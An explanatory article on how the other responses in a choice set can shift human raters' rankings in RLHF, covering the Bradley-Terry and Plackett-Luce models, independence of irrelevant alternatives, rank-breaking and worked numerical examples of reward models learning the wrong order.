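# How the set of responses shown to human raters affects rankings of language-model outputs

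## Why are raters asked to rank several responses at once?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. A rater reads responses to the same prompt and reports which are better, and developers then adjust the model to write more of what raters prefer. Some developers show raters two responses at a time. Others show four or more and ask for a ranking from best to worst, which yields more comparisons for the same amount of reading. The responses to one prompt that a rater sees together form a *choice set*. People often judge a thing by what is next to it, so the other responses in a choice set may affect how a rater orders any two of them. Developers usually treat that order as if it depended only on the two responses being compared.

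### From a ranking to a trained model

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) explains in its opening overview that human judgments are used to correct language models after pre-training. During pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word of an enormous body of text, and it then tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the now-classic method they used to make OpenAI's InstructGPT models. First, people write good answers to a set of prompts, and the developers train a language model to imitate those answers. Next, the model generates several responses to each of many prompts, raters compare the responses, and the developers use the comparisons to train a second model, called a *reward model*. The reward model takes a prompt and a response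 and returns a score, which is higher for responses that raters would tend to prefer. Last, the language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Raters supply no labels at this last stage, so training depends on what the reward model has learned from them, including any mistakes.

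Newer methods such as Direct Preference Optimization leave out the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. They still start from the same kind of human judgments.

Take a user who has spilled red wine on a white cotton shirt and asks how to get it out. The model produces four responses:

- A gives the correct steps in three sentences.
- B gives the same steps, with reasons and alternatives, over a full page.
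- C is as long as B, but repeats itself and leaves out a step.
- D recommends a hot iron, which would set the stain.

A rater might rank four responses in the order A, B, C, D. In the InstructGPT recipe, the developers then split this ranking into six comparisons: A beats B, A beats C, A beats D, B beats C, B beats D and C beats D. For each pair, training raises the reward model's score for the winner and lowers its score for the loser.

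Most of these six statements are unsurprising. Hardly anyone would rank D above A, for example. The statement that A beats B matters more, because both answers are correct and the rater preferred the short one to the full one. If many raters do the same on many prompts, the language model will become terser. Close comparisons therefore shape the model's style, and they are also the ones that something else on the screen could most easily change.

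### How the choice set grew, shrank and grew again

In an early application of RLHF to language models, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues showed raters four continuations of a passage, or four summaries of an article, and asked them to pick the best. This is a *best-of-K choice*, with K equal to four. They used four options because a rater has to read and understand the prompt before judging anything, and a larger set spreads that effort over more responses.

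Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to compare responses rather than score them because people in early experiments found it hard to give consistent, fine-grained scores as absolute numbers. On synthetic tasks, comparisons proved almost as useful as scores. About 5,000 best-of-four choices were enough to change the style of the model's writing, and for summaries they used 60,000.

A year later, an overlapping group switched to pairs. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), raters compared two summaries of a Reddit post. Before comparing them, they wrote down what they took each summary to mean without having seen the post. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one was better. On a subset of these comparisons, the raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while agreement on summaries of Reddit posts in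 the 2019 project had been 46%. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a random guesser would score 50% with two options and 25% with four. The 2020 team also changed how it trained and supervised its raters and credited the high agreement to that procedure, so the higher figure cannot be attributed to the smaller choice set alone.

*WebGPT* (2021), a project on answering questions using a web browser, still used *pairwise collection*, in which raters see two responses and say which is better. Its raters first checked how well each claim in an answer was supported, and finally compared the two answers on a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better".

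The choice set grew again with InstructGPT, for which Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and had them rank between four and nine responses to each prompt, "in order to speed up comparison collection". This is *listwise collection*, in which the rater sees three or more responses at once and ranks them all. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers gather such data, reconstructs the procedure from the paper's text and its screenshot of the interface. The contractor first gave each response a mark from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answered a list of questions about it, such as whether it followed the user's instruction and whether it contained violent content. The contractor then ranked the whole set, and was encouraged to declare ties between responses of similar quality. Marking each response first may have made contractors' judgements depend less on the other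 responses in the set, but the same person marked every response to a prompt and could well have compared later ones with earlier ones.

Ranking several responses at once collects comparisons faster because a ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, a number that grows roughly with the square of K.

| Responses ranked together | Pairs obtained | Responses to read in one ranking | Responses to read if each pair came separately |
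|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| 6 | 15 | 6 | 30 |
| 9 | 36 | 9 | 72 |

Ranking saves less work than the last two columns suggest, because someone ordering nine long texts will reread several of them, and a developer who collects pairs would rarely ask for all 36. Still, it produces many comparisons. The longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* lists 33,207 training prompts for the reward model. At six to 36 pairs per prompt, that makes between about 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, less any ties. Asking raters only to pick the best of four responses gives just three pairs per prompt, because the other three responses aren't ranked against each other.

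### Formats in use in 2025 and 2026

The 2022 recipe is no longer standard, and raters now usually compare two responses again. Lambert (2026) calls pairwise preferences the default method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook last revised in September 2026. The largest recent open collections of human preferences that Lambert points to come from the chipmaker NVIDIA. One of these, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), contains 40,476 samples. For each sample, three to five annotators saw two responses from different models and either chose one of six grades of preference or declared that neither response was valid. For NVIDIA's earlier *HelpSteer* (2023), the company's model had produced four responses to every prompt, and annotators had scored them attribute by attribute.

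Smaller projects also collect both comparisons and judgments of individual responses. In *PrivacyAlign* (2026), annotators compared two responses and marked whether each one leaked sensitive information. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), annotators checked each response separately for factual grounding, safety and format before comparing responses side by side. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) provides 31,250 human labels, including both ratings from 1 to 5 and pairwise preferences.

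Some recent datasets still ask annotators to compare more than two responses at once. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, a Meta dataset with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 annotators in five countries. Each annotator picked the best of four responses. For *IndoPref* (2025), an Indonesian dataset, annotators rated five responses for relevance and fluency and named one as the best overall. OpenAI still uses full rankings in some of its research. For *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people from 19 countries rank four responses to each prompt. In a follow-up, 982 people ranked three, and the researchers broke those rankings into pairs for analysis. The researchers wanted to find out which values lie behind people's preferences, so the study doesn't show that OpenAI uses full rankings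 to train its products.

Nobody outside the companies can say what share of the human judgments behind current models comes from choice sets of three or more. *Decoding Alignment* notes that OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 describes the process only briefly and refers back to the earlier work. Lambert calls the collection of human preferences one of the most opaque parts of the method and reports that leading laboratories guard such data as a competitive advantage. The laboratories also use judgments by AI models, in proportions that outsiders do not know. Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists for annotation. This shows that human judgments were still valuable, but not how many responses the specialists see at a time.

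Developers who use larger sets also choose what goes into them, so raters may compare near-copies in one project and deliberately different responses in another. Ziegler and colleagues drew the four options for their initial training data from a single model. For the opening turn of each Community Alignment conversation, one model wrote three responses under instructions to express different values in each, and the researchers added a fourth that a Llama model had written without such instructions. In the CoVal follow-up, the three responses were an earlier favourite and two rewrites of it.

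### The question

In the wine stain example, the rater put A, the short answer, above B, the full one, while C and D were also on the screen. Would the same rater still put A above B if D were gone? What if the rambling C were replaced by an answer even shorter than A that left out half the steps?

Repeating the task once could not settle this, because raters do not always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people who judged the same two responses in two sessions preferred the same one in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called one response much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better. Raters also differ from one another. Ouyang and colleagues found that their contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. The question therefore has to be about how often raters prefer one response to another. If 60 of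 100 raters rank A above B in one choice set, will about 60 of 100 do so in another? The statistical models that turn rankings into scores assume a strict form of this stability, called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The effect of the choice set is easy to confuse with other influences on raters. The most familiar is position on the screen, since a rater may favour whichever response comes first. Wang and colleagues checked for this and found an average preference of −0.003 on a scale from −3 to 3, so neither position had a noticeable advantage. Researchers can deal with position by shuffling the responses, as the IndoPref team did, so that A comes before B as often as after it. Shuffling doesn't address the effect of the choice set, because raters comparing A and B still see C and D, whatever order the four responses appear in.

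Stiennon and colleagues found that raters preferred their model's summaries partly because they were longer. When they controlled for length, the rate at which raters preferred those summaries to human-written ones dropped by about 5 percentage points, to roughly 65%. But a response has the same length in every choice set, so a rater with a fixed preference for long answers would favour B over A whether or not C was present. The choice set matters only if it changes that preference, for example if seeing the rambling C makes B's full page seem more tiresome or more worthwhile.

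Zhang and colleagues studied the related problem of responses that raters never see. When they drew four responses from an ordinary chat model, 60 to 80% of the sets contained none that leaned towards traditional values, or none that leaned towards what sociologists call survival values, such as economic and physical security. Raters who would have preferred such a response could not choose one. This limits what researchers can learn from a dataset, even if every rater's view of A and B stays the same.

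Lambert lists the number of options among the things that may change what people report, but gives no measurement of the effect. It is hard to measure with data like InstructGPT's. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues had most comparisons judged by only one contractor each, so for most prompts one person ranked one set of responses once. The data therefore don't show how the same person would have ranked any two of those responses relative to each other in a different set.

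## What do reward models assume when they turn rankings into scores?

Developers turn rankings into scores using a statistical model of the rater, a formula that uses the responses' scores to calculate the probability that a rater will give a particular answer. They then adjust the reward model to make the raters' actual answers as probable as possible, a method called maximum likelihood. Most developers use the Bradley–Terry model for pairs or the Plackett–Luce model for rankings, and *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) calls such models pervasive in the later training of language models.

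### From a pair to a full ranking

Give each response a positive weight, w, which is larger for better responses. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, makes the probability that A beats B equal to A's share of the two weights:

P(A beats B) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

Suppose the four answers about the wine stain have weights of 4 for A, 3 for B, 2 for C and 1 for D. These weights keep the arithmetic simple, though advice to iron the stain would deserve a much smaller one. A then beats B with probability 4/7, or 57%, and beats D with probability 4/5, or 80%.

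Reward models output scores rather than weights. A response's score, r, is the natural logarithm of its weight, which turns the formula into

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

A scores 1.39 and B scores 1.10, and the difference of 0.29 again gives 57%. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged, so a single score means nothing on its own. The InstructGPT team therefore had to choose a zero point, and shifted the scores so that human-written answers averaged zero.

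For a best-of-K choice, developers use a rule that the psychologist Duncan Luce published in 1959. Each response's chance of coming first is its share of the total weight in the choice set:

P(A is best of A, B, C, D) = w(A) / (w(A) + w(B) + w(C) + w(D)) = 4/10

B's chance is 30%, C's is 20% and D's is 10%. With only two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

The Plackett–Luce model extends Luce's rule to a full ranking by treating it as a series of choices. The rater picks the best response, sets it aside, picks the best of what remains, and continues to the end. The ranking A, B, C, D has probability

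4/10 × 3/6 × 2/3 × 1/1 = 0.133

Four responses can be ranked in 24 orders, so if all the weights are equal, each order has a probability of 0.042. Developers can train a reward model directly on this formula by maximising the probability of the raters' rankings. According to Lambert, the developers of Starling, an early open chat model, did this.

### The loss InstructGPT used

Ouyang and colleagues split each ranking into pairs instead. For every pair, they took the Bradley–Terry probability of the result that the rater had reported, and computed its negative logarithm. This number, the loss, is close to zero when the reward model gave the reported result a high probability, and grows as that probability falls. They then averaged it over all K(K − 1)/2 pairs in the ranking. For A, B, C, D and the weights above:

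| Reported result | Bradley–Terry probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A above B | 4/7 = 0.571 | 0.560 |
| A above C | 4/6 = 0.667 | 0.405 |
| A above D | 4/5 = 0.800 | 0.223 |
| B above C | 3/5 = 0.600 | 0.511 |
| B above D | 3/4 = 0.750 | 0.288 |
| C above D | 2/3 = 0.667 | 0.405 |
| Average | | 0.399 |

A reward model that gave all four responses the same score would have a loss of 0.693 on every pair. During training, the scores in each pair move apart in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite result. The model gave a probability of 0.43 to B ranking above A and 0.20 to D ranking above A, so the closer comparison, A against B, moves the scores about twice as much. Averaging the losses within each choice set, rather than summing them, keeps large sets, which have many pairs, from dominating training.

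The six comparisons depend on one another. A rater who ranks A above B and B above C must also rank A above C. Six separate yes-or-no answers could combine in 64 ways, but only 24 of those combinations are rankings. Multiplying the six probabilities in the table, as if the comparisons were independent, gives 0.091, well below the 0.133 that the Plackett–Luce model assigns to the same ranking. The comparisons also come from one person who read each response once, so if that person misreads B, all three comparisons involving B may be wrong.

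*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that when the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, a single pass through it made the reward model overfit, meaning that it fitted the training comparisons at the expense of new ones. Each response in a set of K appears in K − 1 pairs, so a response from a set of nine could contribute to eight separate updates to the model. The team fixed this by keeping all the pairs from one ranking in the same training batch, the examples used for a single update. The overfitting stopped, and the reward model's predictions on new comparisons became much more accurate. Training also took less computation, because the reward model could score each response once rather than once for every pair. Batching prevents repeated updates on the same responses, but the loss still adds up the pairs as if each were a separate observation.

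The Plackett–Luce model accounts for the links between pairs that share a response, but it treats pairs with no response in common, such as A–B and C–D, as independent, even when one person judges both. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) points out that if the model were literally true, a researcher could put several copies of A and B on one screen and get several independent comparisons from a single ranking. The paper warns that this advantage may be an artifact of the model, since the same person is unlikely to rank each copy of the pair independently.

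### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

Under Luce's rule, A's chance of being picked from the four responses is 40% and B's is 30%. If D disappears, the total weight falls from 10 to 9, and the chances rise to 44% and 33%. Both change, but their ratio stays at 4 to 3, because the total weight is the same in both fractions and cancels out. This is *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or IIA. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF and IIA*, state it formally. For any two responses x and y, and any two choice sets S and T that contain both of them,

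P(x is best in S) / P(y is best in S) = P(x is best in T) / P(y is best in T)

Conversely, if every response has some chance of coming first and the equation always holds, then some set of weights reproduces all the choice probabilities through Luce's rule. A developer who trains on best-of-K choices with this rule therefore assumes IIA.

IIA concerns which response comes first, but someone who splits rankings into pairs needs to know how often A ranks above B, whatever their positions. *Pairwise invariance* is the condition that this frequency is the same in every choice set.

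Rankings that follow the Plackett–Luce model always satisfy it. Imagine a rater building a ranking from the top. At some step, the rater picks A or B for the first time, and whichever it is will stand higher in the finished ranking. Whatever else remains at that step, A's chance and B's chance are in the ratio w(A) to w(B), by IIA. So A comes out higher with probability

w(A) / (w(A) + w(B))

no matter how many other responses there were or how soon the step came. In the example, A comes first 40% of the time, which settles the matter at once. C or D comes first 30% of the time, and then A still has a 4/7 chance of finishing above B. That makes 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/7 = 4/7, the same as if the rater had seen only A and B.

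This is also the Bradley–Terry probability, so each pair taken from a Plackett–Luce ranking follows the Bradley–Terry model. *A unified analysis of likelihood-based estimators in the Plackett–Luce model* (2023) calls this property the internal consistency of the Plackett–Luce model. A statistician can therefore treat the pairs as Bradley–Terry data, but this ignores the dependence between pairs from the same ranking.

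In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) compared training a reward model on the probability of each whole ranking with InstructGPT's method of splitting the ranking into pairs. They assumed that raters follow the Plackett–Luce model and that a response's score is a weighted sum of known features. Under these assumptions, both methods converge on the true scores. The bounds on their error shrink with the square root of the number of rankings, so halving them takes about four times the data. With enough data, training on whole rankings gives estimates that vary less around the true scores. With limited data, the guarantee for whole rankings is weaker than the one for pairs and worsens quickly as the number of responses per ranking grows, but they attribute this to a loose proof.

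The gain in efficiency may be small in practice. Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback*, had an AI model rank three, four or five images of a simulated robot arm at a time. They then trained Plackett–Luce reward models on the whole rankings and other reward models on the same kind of rankings split into pairs. Robots trained with the two kinds of reward model performed about equally well, and neither kind was consistently better. The labels came from a machine and the tasks were physical, so the result is weak evidence about people judging text. Katkuri and colleagues also cite theoretical work by Lee, Yi and Oh in which whole rankings had the statistical advantage but splitting performed better in experiments.

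Zhu and colleagues' proofs assume the Plackett–Luce model. They show that InstructGPT's method is sound if raters behave as the model describes, but they do not establish whether raters do.

### Ranking from the top or from the bottom

People don't have to rank from the top. A rater ranking four answers about a wine stain might well start by rejecting the hot-iron answer, then reject the rambling one, and only then choose between A and B. This order matters because the Plackett–Luce model assumes that raters pick the best answer first and work down.

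Ranking responses from best to worst and ranking them from worst to best give the same probabilities for pairs, but slightly different ones for rankings of three or more. Suppose responses B, C and D have weights of 3, 2 and 1. A rater who picks the best response first, with chances proportional to the weights, produces the order B, C, D with probability 3/6 × 2/3 = 0.333. A rater who picks the worst first, with chances proportional to the inverse weights of 1/3, 1/2 and 1, picks D with probability 6/11 and then C rather than B with probability 3/5, so the same order has probability 6/11 × 3/5 = 0.327. When only B and C are compared, B wins 60% of the time under either procedure.

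Each procedure corresponds to an assumption about how raters' impressions vary. In a *random utility model*, each response has an average value plus an independent random amount, and the rater ranks the responses by their totals. If the random amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail, the result is the Plackett–Luce model, in which a response occasionally seems far better than usual. Reversing the curve gives the worst-first model, in which a response occasionally seems far worse than usual. An ordinary symmetric bell curve gives neither model.

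A rater who works from the bottom in this way violates IIA. When only B and C are shown, B is 1.5 times as likely as C to be ranked first. When D is added, B comes first 53.2% of the time and C 33.9%, so the ratio rises to 1.57. B still finishes above C in 60% of rankings, as it did without D. The violation is small here, but it shows that a model can satisfy pairwise invariance without satisfying IIA.

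### Which comparisons can be taken from a ranking?

InstructGPT's method uses every pair, but a developer could save computing time by keeping only some of them, such as the top response paired with each of the others, or each response paired with the one ranked directly below it. Statisticians call a rule for choosing which pairs to use a *breaking*. A breaking is consistent if the estimated scores converge to the true scores as the number of rankings grows.

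Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Generalized Method-of-Moments for Rank Aggregation*, proved that using all pairs is consistent for the Plackett–Luce model. So is using only the pairs that involve one of the top few places. Using only neighbours in the ranking is inconsistent unless all the responses are equally good, even though it looks like a natural way to avoid redundant pairs. A year later, Azari Soufiani, Parkes and Xia (2014), in *Computing Parametric Ranking Models via Rank-Breaking*, found exactly which breakings work for several kinds of rater:

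- If raters follow the Plackett–Luce model, a breaking is consistent only if it is built from blocks that compare the response in one place with every response below it.
- If raters choose the worst first, each block must instead compare the response in one place with every response above it.
- If raters' impressions vary along a symmetric bell curve, only the full set of pairs is consistent.

The table below uses responses B, C and D to show how the choice of breaking matters. The true share of raters who prefer B to C is 60%. Each figure in the table is the share a developer would find using only the B–C comparisons that a given breaking keeps.

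| Comparisons kept from each ranking | Raters choose the best first | Raters choose the worst first |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| First place against the others | 60.0% | 61.0% |
| Neighbours only | 57.8% | 58.7% |
| The others against last place | 64.0% | 60.0% |

Using only neighbouring pairs gives the wrong answer because how much a rater likes B affects both whether B and C end up side by side and which of them ranks higher. Only the full set of pairs gives the right answer in both columns, so a developer who uses it does not need to know whether raters start from the top or the bottom. These proofs concern a different fitting technique from InstructGPT's, but *Composite Marginal Likelihood Methods for Random Utility Models* (2018) reaches matching conclusions for techniques that maximise likelihood, including InstructGPT's.

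The guarantee covers only complete rankings. *Data-driven Rank Breaking for Efficient Rank Aggregation* (2016) considers partial rankings, in which the rater has left some responses unordered. It is common to take every pair that a partial ranking implies and count them all equally, but this leaves an error that no amount of data removes. The bottom row of the table shows a simple case, in which the rater names only the worst response and a developer records a win for each of the others. InstructGPT's contractors could declare ties, and a ranking with ties is also incomplete, so the guarantee doesn't strictly extend to their data.

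Real rankings may not fit the model. The 2013 paper also tried its methods on 5,000 rankings of ten kinds of sushi. The all-pairs method had matched the standard Plackett–Luce fit on artificial data, but on the sushi rankings it did worse at recovering the weights that the standard fit gave for the full dataset. Azari Soufiani, Chen and colleagues attributed this mainly to the Plackett–Luce model's poor fit to the sushi rankings. When the model is wrong, two methods that should agree can produce different scores.

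### Raters with fixed values

Splitting a ranking into all its pairs does not require the Plackett–Luce model. It is enough for each rater to have a private value for every response, fixed in advance, and to rank by those values. A rater who values A above B will put A above B in every choice set, so the share of raters who do so cannot depend on the choice set. Raters may disagree with one another in any way, and their values may change from day to day, as long as the changes do not depend on which responses are shown. In all these cases, pairwise invariance holds, and pairs taken from rankings have the same frequencies as pairs that raters judge separately.

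IIA is much easier to break. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters always prefer short answers and 40 always prefer full-page ones. If they are shown a short answer A and a full-page answer B, 60 choose A and 40 choose B, a ratio of 1.5. Then add E, another full-page answer, which half of each group prefers to B. A still gets 60 first choices, but B and E get 20 each, so the ratio of A to B doubles to 3. In full rankings, the same 60 raters still put A above B.

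Three developers who collected this set of judgments could reach three different conclusions about A and B:

| What the developer trains on | Estimated chance that A beats B |
|---|---|
| All pairs from each ranking, with the Bradley–Terry model | 60% |
| The best of the three, with Luce's rule | 75% |
| The full ranking, with the Plackett–Luce model | 55% |

Luce's rule overstates A's lead because it uses the 60–20 split without adjustment. The Plackett–Luce model understates that lead. All 40 raters who put one full answer first put the other second, ahead of A. The model can't represent a group of raters who like full answers, so it can account for these rankings only by lowering A's weight. Xu and colleagues argue that preferences over text routinely violate IIA because many possible responses to a prompt are virtually equivalent.

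Pairwise invariance fails if the other responses change how a rater values A relative to B. For example, if reading the rambling C makes B's full page seem more tiresome, 70% of raters might prefer A to B with C on the screen, but only 60% without it. If the rankings made with C on the screen were split into pairs, the reward model would be trained on the 70%, and it has no input for what else the rater saw. Better statistical methods cannot recover the 60% from those rankings alone, because the rankings don't show whether a rater was swayed by C or always preferred A.

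### Luce's condition and Arrow's

Some papers on alignment use "independence of irrelevant alternatives" to mean a different condition, from voting theory, which goes back to the economist Kenneth Arrow's work of around 1950. A voting rule combines many people's rankings into one result. It satisfies Arrow's condition if the order it gives A and B depends only on how each voter ranks those two against each other. Luce's condition concerns the probabilities with which people choose, before anyone combines their answers.

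*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses Arrow's version. In its example, three of five people prefer blue to red, so blue wins. When green is added, those three rank the colours blue, red, green, and the other two rank them red, green, blue. Counting each person's preference in each pair as one win now gives red seven wins, blue six and green two. Citing earlier work, the paper explains that standard RLHF in effect orders responses by this count, so red gets the highest reward although a majority still prefers blue.

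Every person in this example has a fixed order, so blue beats red by three to two with or without green, and pairwise invariance holds perfectly. The reversal happens because no single set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit all the comparisons. Blue narrowly beats red and red always beats green, so under the model blue should also always beat green, but it wins only three times out of five. The fitted scores are a compromise between these results, in which red scores higher than blue.

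The same thing would happen if each person had only seen the colours two at a time, so switching to pairwise collection would not fix it. Maura-Rivero and colleagues instead propose a different way of combining preferences. When a paper reports that RLHF violates IIA in Arrow's sense, the problem is in how training combines people's judgments. It can arise even if no rater's view of two responses ever depends on which others are shown.

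## Can the choice set mislead a reward model when no rater is swayed?

A reward model can learn the wrong ranking from people whose preferences never change. Xu and colleagues give the example of guessing someone's favourite pet, where the possible responses are "dog", "cat" and "feline". Half the population prefers dogs and half prefers cats, and the cat lovers don't care whether the response is "cat" or "feline". Given only "dog" and "cat", half the people choose each. Given all three, half still choose "dog", but the cat lovers split between the synonyms, so "cat" and "feline" each get a quarter of the choices.

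Luce's rule cannot describe both results. Equal weights fit the pair, but they would give each of the three words a third of the choices. A developer who fits the rule to the three-way choices will conclude that "dog" has twice the weight of "cat" and should beat it 67% of the time. The true figure is 50%, and the estimate is too high because the synonym takes choices away from "cat". Gerard Debreu raised this objection in 1960, in a review of Luce's book. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known version with red and blue buses.

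### When the majority loses

Xu and colleagues turn the pet example into a general model. There are two kinds of response, such as conservative and liberal political commentary, and two types of rater. Each rater likes every response of one kind equally, gets nothing from the other kind, and picks at random among those of the favoured kind. The language model the developer wants to improve also writes the responses in the choice sets. The reward model gives one score to each kind.

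If the reward model starts out scoring both kinds of response equally, Luce's rule predicts that raters will choose every response in a set equally often. A kind that fills three quarters of the set should then receive 75% of the choices. If it receives only 70%, training lowers its score, even though 70% of raters prefer it.

Sets that contain only one kind reveal nothing about how the kinds compare. What matters is the average share of the majority's kind in mixed sets, which the paper's Proposition 4 calculates. If a fraction ζ of the language model's responses are of the majority's kind, and each choice set holds K of them, that average share is

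F = (ζ − ζ^K) / (1 − ζ^K − (1 − ζ)^K)

The denominator is the chance that a set is mixed. A reward model trained on best-of-K choices with Luce's rule ranks the two kinds in the wrong order if the majority makes up less than a fraction F of the raters. The table shows how large the majority must be to avoid this.

| Responses in each set | 60% of responses are the majority's kind | 80% are | 90% are |
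|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 53% | 60% | 63% |
| 4 | 56% | 66% | 71% |
| 9 | 60% | 77% | 84% |

A mixed pair has one response of each kind, so the threshold for pairs is 50% and any majority exceeds it. In larger sets, the threshold rises as the language model gets better at writing what most people want, because the popular responses compete with one another more often. If the language model wrote both kinds equally often, the threshold would be 50% for any set size. If it mostly wrote the minority's kind, the fitted scores would exaggerate the majority's lead.

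In simulations with a 60% majority and a language model that wrote the majority's kind 80% of the time, training on pairs produced a model that consistently wrote what the majority wanted, while training on larger sets produced one that consistently wrote what the minority wanted. A 60% majority is exactly at the threshold for sets of three, a case the proposition does not cover, and below the threshold for sets of four or more.

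Proposition 4 shows that, in addition to the wrong order, the trained language model stops writing the majority's kind of response altogether as the data grow. This result depends on how Xu and colleagues set up the last stage of training. They increase the weight on reward with the number of choices but keep the penalty for departing from the original model fixed, so even a tiny gap in scores eventually determines which kind the model writes. If the balance between reward and penalty were fixed, the model would shift towards the minority's kind but still write some of the majority's. Direct Preference Optimization fails under the same conditions.

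Some other training methods fail even when raters see only pairs. In *inclusive learning*, a response's score is the probability that the language model gives it. Suppose 60% of raters prefer one idea and 40% prefer another. Training then makes each wording of the first idea 1.5 times as probable as each wording of the second. If both ideas have ten wordings, the model expresses the first 60% of the time, as it should. If the second idea has 100 wordings, the model expresses the first only 13% of the time (15/115). Xu and colleagues expect this to favour long answers, since there are more ways to word them. The choice set doesn't cause this failure, because raters need never see the extra wordings.

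### The Oppenheimer experiment

To see whether a real reward model would behave this way, Xu and colleagues used the prompt "Did Oppenheimer win a Nobel Prize?" OpenAI's GPT-3.5 tended to reply with a short "no", while GPT-4 added some background, such as Oppenheimer's part in the Manhattan Project. They sampled 100 answers from each model for training and validation, and another 100 from each for testing.

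GPT-4 also simulated the raters. For 30% of the choices, it was told to pick the best answer for someone who wanted a concise reply, and for the other 70%, the best answer for someone trying to learn more. It chose one of its own answers about 70% of the time, whether the set had two answers or four.

The team made two training datasets of 800 choices each. In the first, every choice set held one answer from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. In the second, every set held one from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4. The reward models were built on PaLM 2 XXS, a small Google language model, and tested on 1,000 pairs of new answers. The reward model trained on pairs predicted about 70% of the choices correctly, which is the accuracy expected of a model that always favours GPT-4 when 30% of raters disagree. The one trained on sets of four predicted fewer than 50% correctly and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers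 higher.

The ranking reversed because GPT-4 wrote three quarters of the answers in each set of four but received only 70% of the choices. Its three answers got about 23% each, against 30% for the single answer from GPT-3.5, so Luce's rule gives GPT-3.5's answer 1.29 times the weight of each GPT-4 answer. If 80% of the raters had favoured GPT-4, the fitted model would have ranked the two correctly, but it would have put GPT-4's chance of beating GPT-3.5 in a pair at 57% instead of 80%.

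The paper's explanation of this result contains a minor error. In its example, a rater picks a concise answer over one informative answer with probability 2/5, and the paper states that under IIA this probability would rise to 2/3 with three informative answers. It would actually fall to 2/11, because the concise answer has weight 2 and each informative answer has weight 3. The experimental results do not depend on this figure.

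The experiment is weak evidence about human raters. Xu and colleagues present only one prompt, though they report that others led to similar results. They chose the three-to-one mix and created the two groups of raters through their instructions to GPT-4. How often a vote splits like this in practice depends on whether people who like one response also like similar ones. Xu and colleagues assumed that they do and did not measure it.

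### One population, three losses

InstructGPT's developers trained on pairs taken from full rankings, not on top choices alone. Xu and colleagues' paper describes a thought experiment in which every choice set holds the same three responses. Extending it to full rankings could show whether the same failure would occur.

Of the raters, 60% like y1 and y2 equally and prefer both to y3. The other 40% put y3 first and are indifferent between y1 and y2. If raters order equally good responses at random, they produce four rankings:

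| Ranking | Share of raters |
|---|---|
| y1, y2, y3 | 30% |
| y2, y1, y3 | 30% |
| y3, y1, y2 | 20% |
| y3, y2, y1 | 20% |

So y1 and y2 each beat y3 in 60% of rankings. Only the ratios between weights matter, so we can give y1 and y2 a weight of 1 each and call y3's weight v.

A developer who trains on the top choice alone sees y3 come first 40% of the time. Under Luce's rule,

v / (2 + v) = 0.4

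and so v = 4/3. The reward model scores y3 above the other two, although most raters put it last.

A developer who fits the Plackett–Luce model to the whole rankings gets a different answer. Each ranking that ends in y3 has a probability of 1/(2 + v) × 1/(1 + v), and each ranking that begins with y3 has a probability of v/(2 + v) × 1/2. Since 60% of the rankings are of the first sort and 40% of the second, the average log-probability, leaving out a constant, is

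0.4 ln v − ln(2 + v) − 0.6 ln(1 + v)

This is greatest where its slope is zero:

0.4/v − 1/(2 + v) − 0.6/(1 + v) = 0

Multiplying out the fractions gives 1.2v² + v − 0.8 = 0, whose positive solution is v = 1/2. The order is now right, but the weight is too low. When a rater picks y1 or y2 first, y3 always loses the next choice too. The Plackett–Luce model treats that second loss as separate evidence against y3, even though both losses come from the same preference.

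If the developer instead splits the rankings into all their pairs, y3 wins 40% of its comparisons with y1 and 40% of its comparisons with y2, while y1 and y2 split theirs evenly. The Bradley–Terry model can match all three results at once:

v / (1 + v) = 0.4

This gives v = 2/3, which is exact.

| What the developer trains on | Weight of y3 | Predicted chance that y3 beats y1 |
|---|---|---|
| Best of three, with Luce's rule | 4/3 | 57% |
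| Full rankings, with the Plackett–Luce model | 1/2 | 33% |
| All pairs from full rankings, with the Bradley–Terry model | 2/3 | 40% |
| True share of raters | | 40% |

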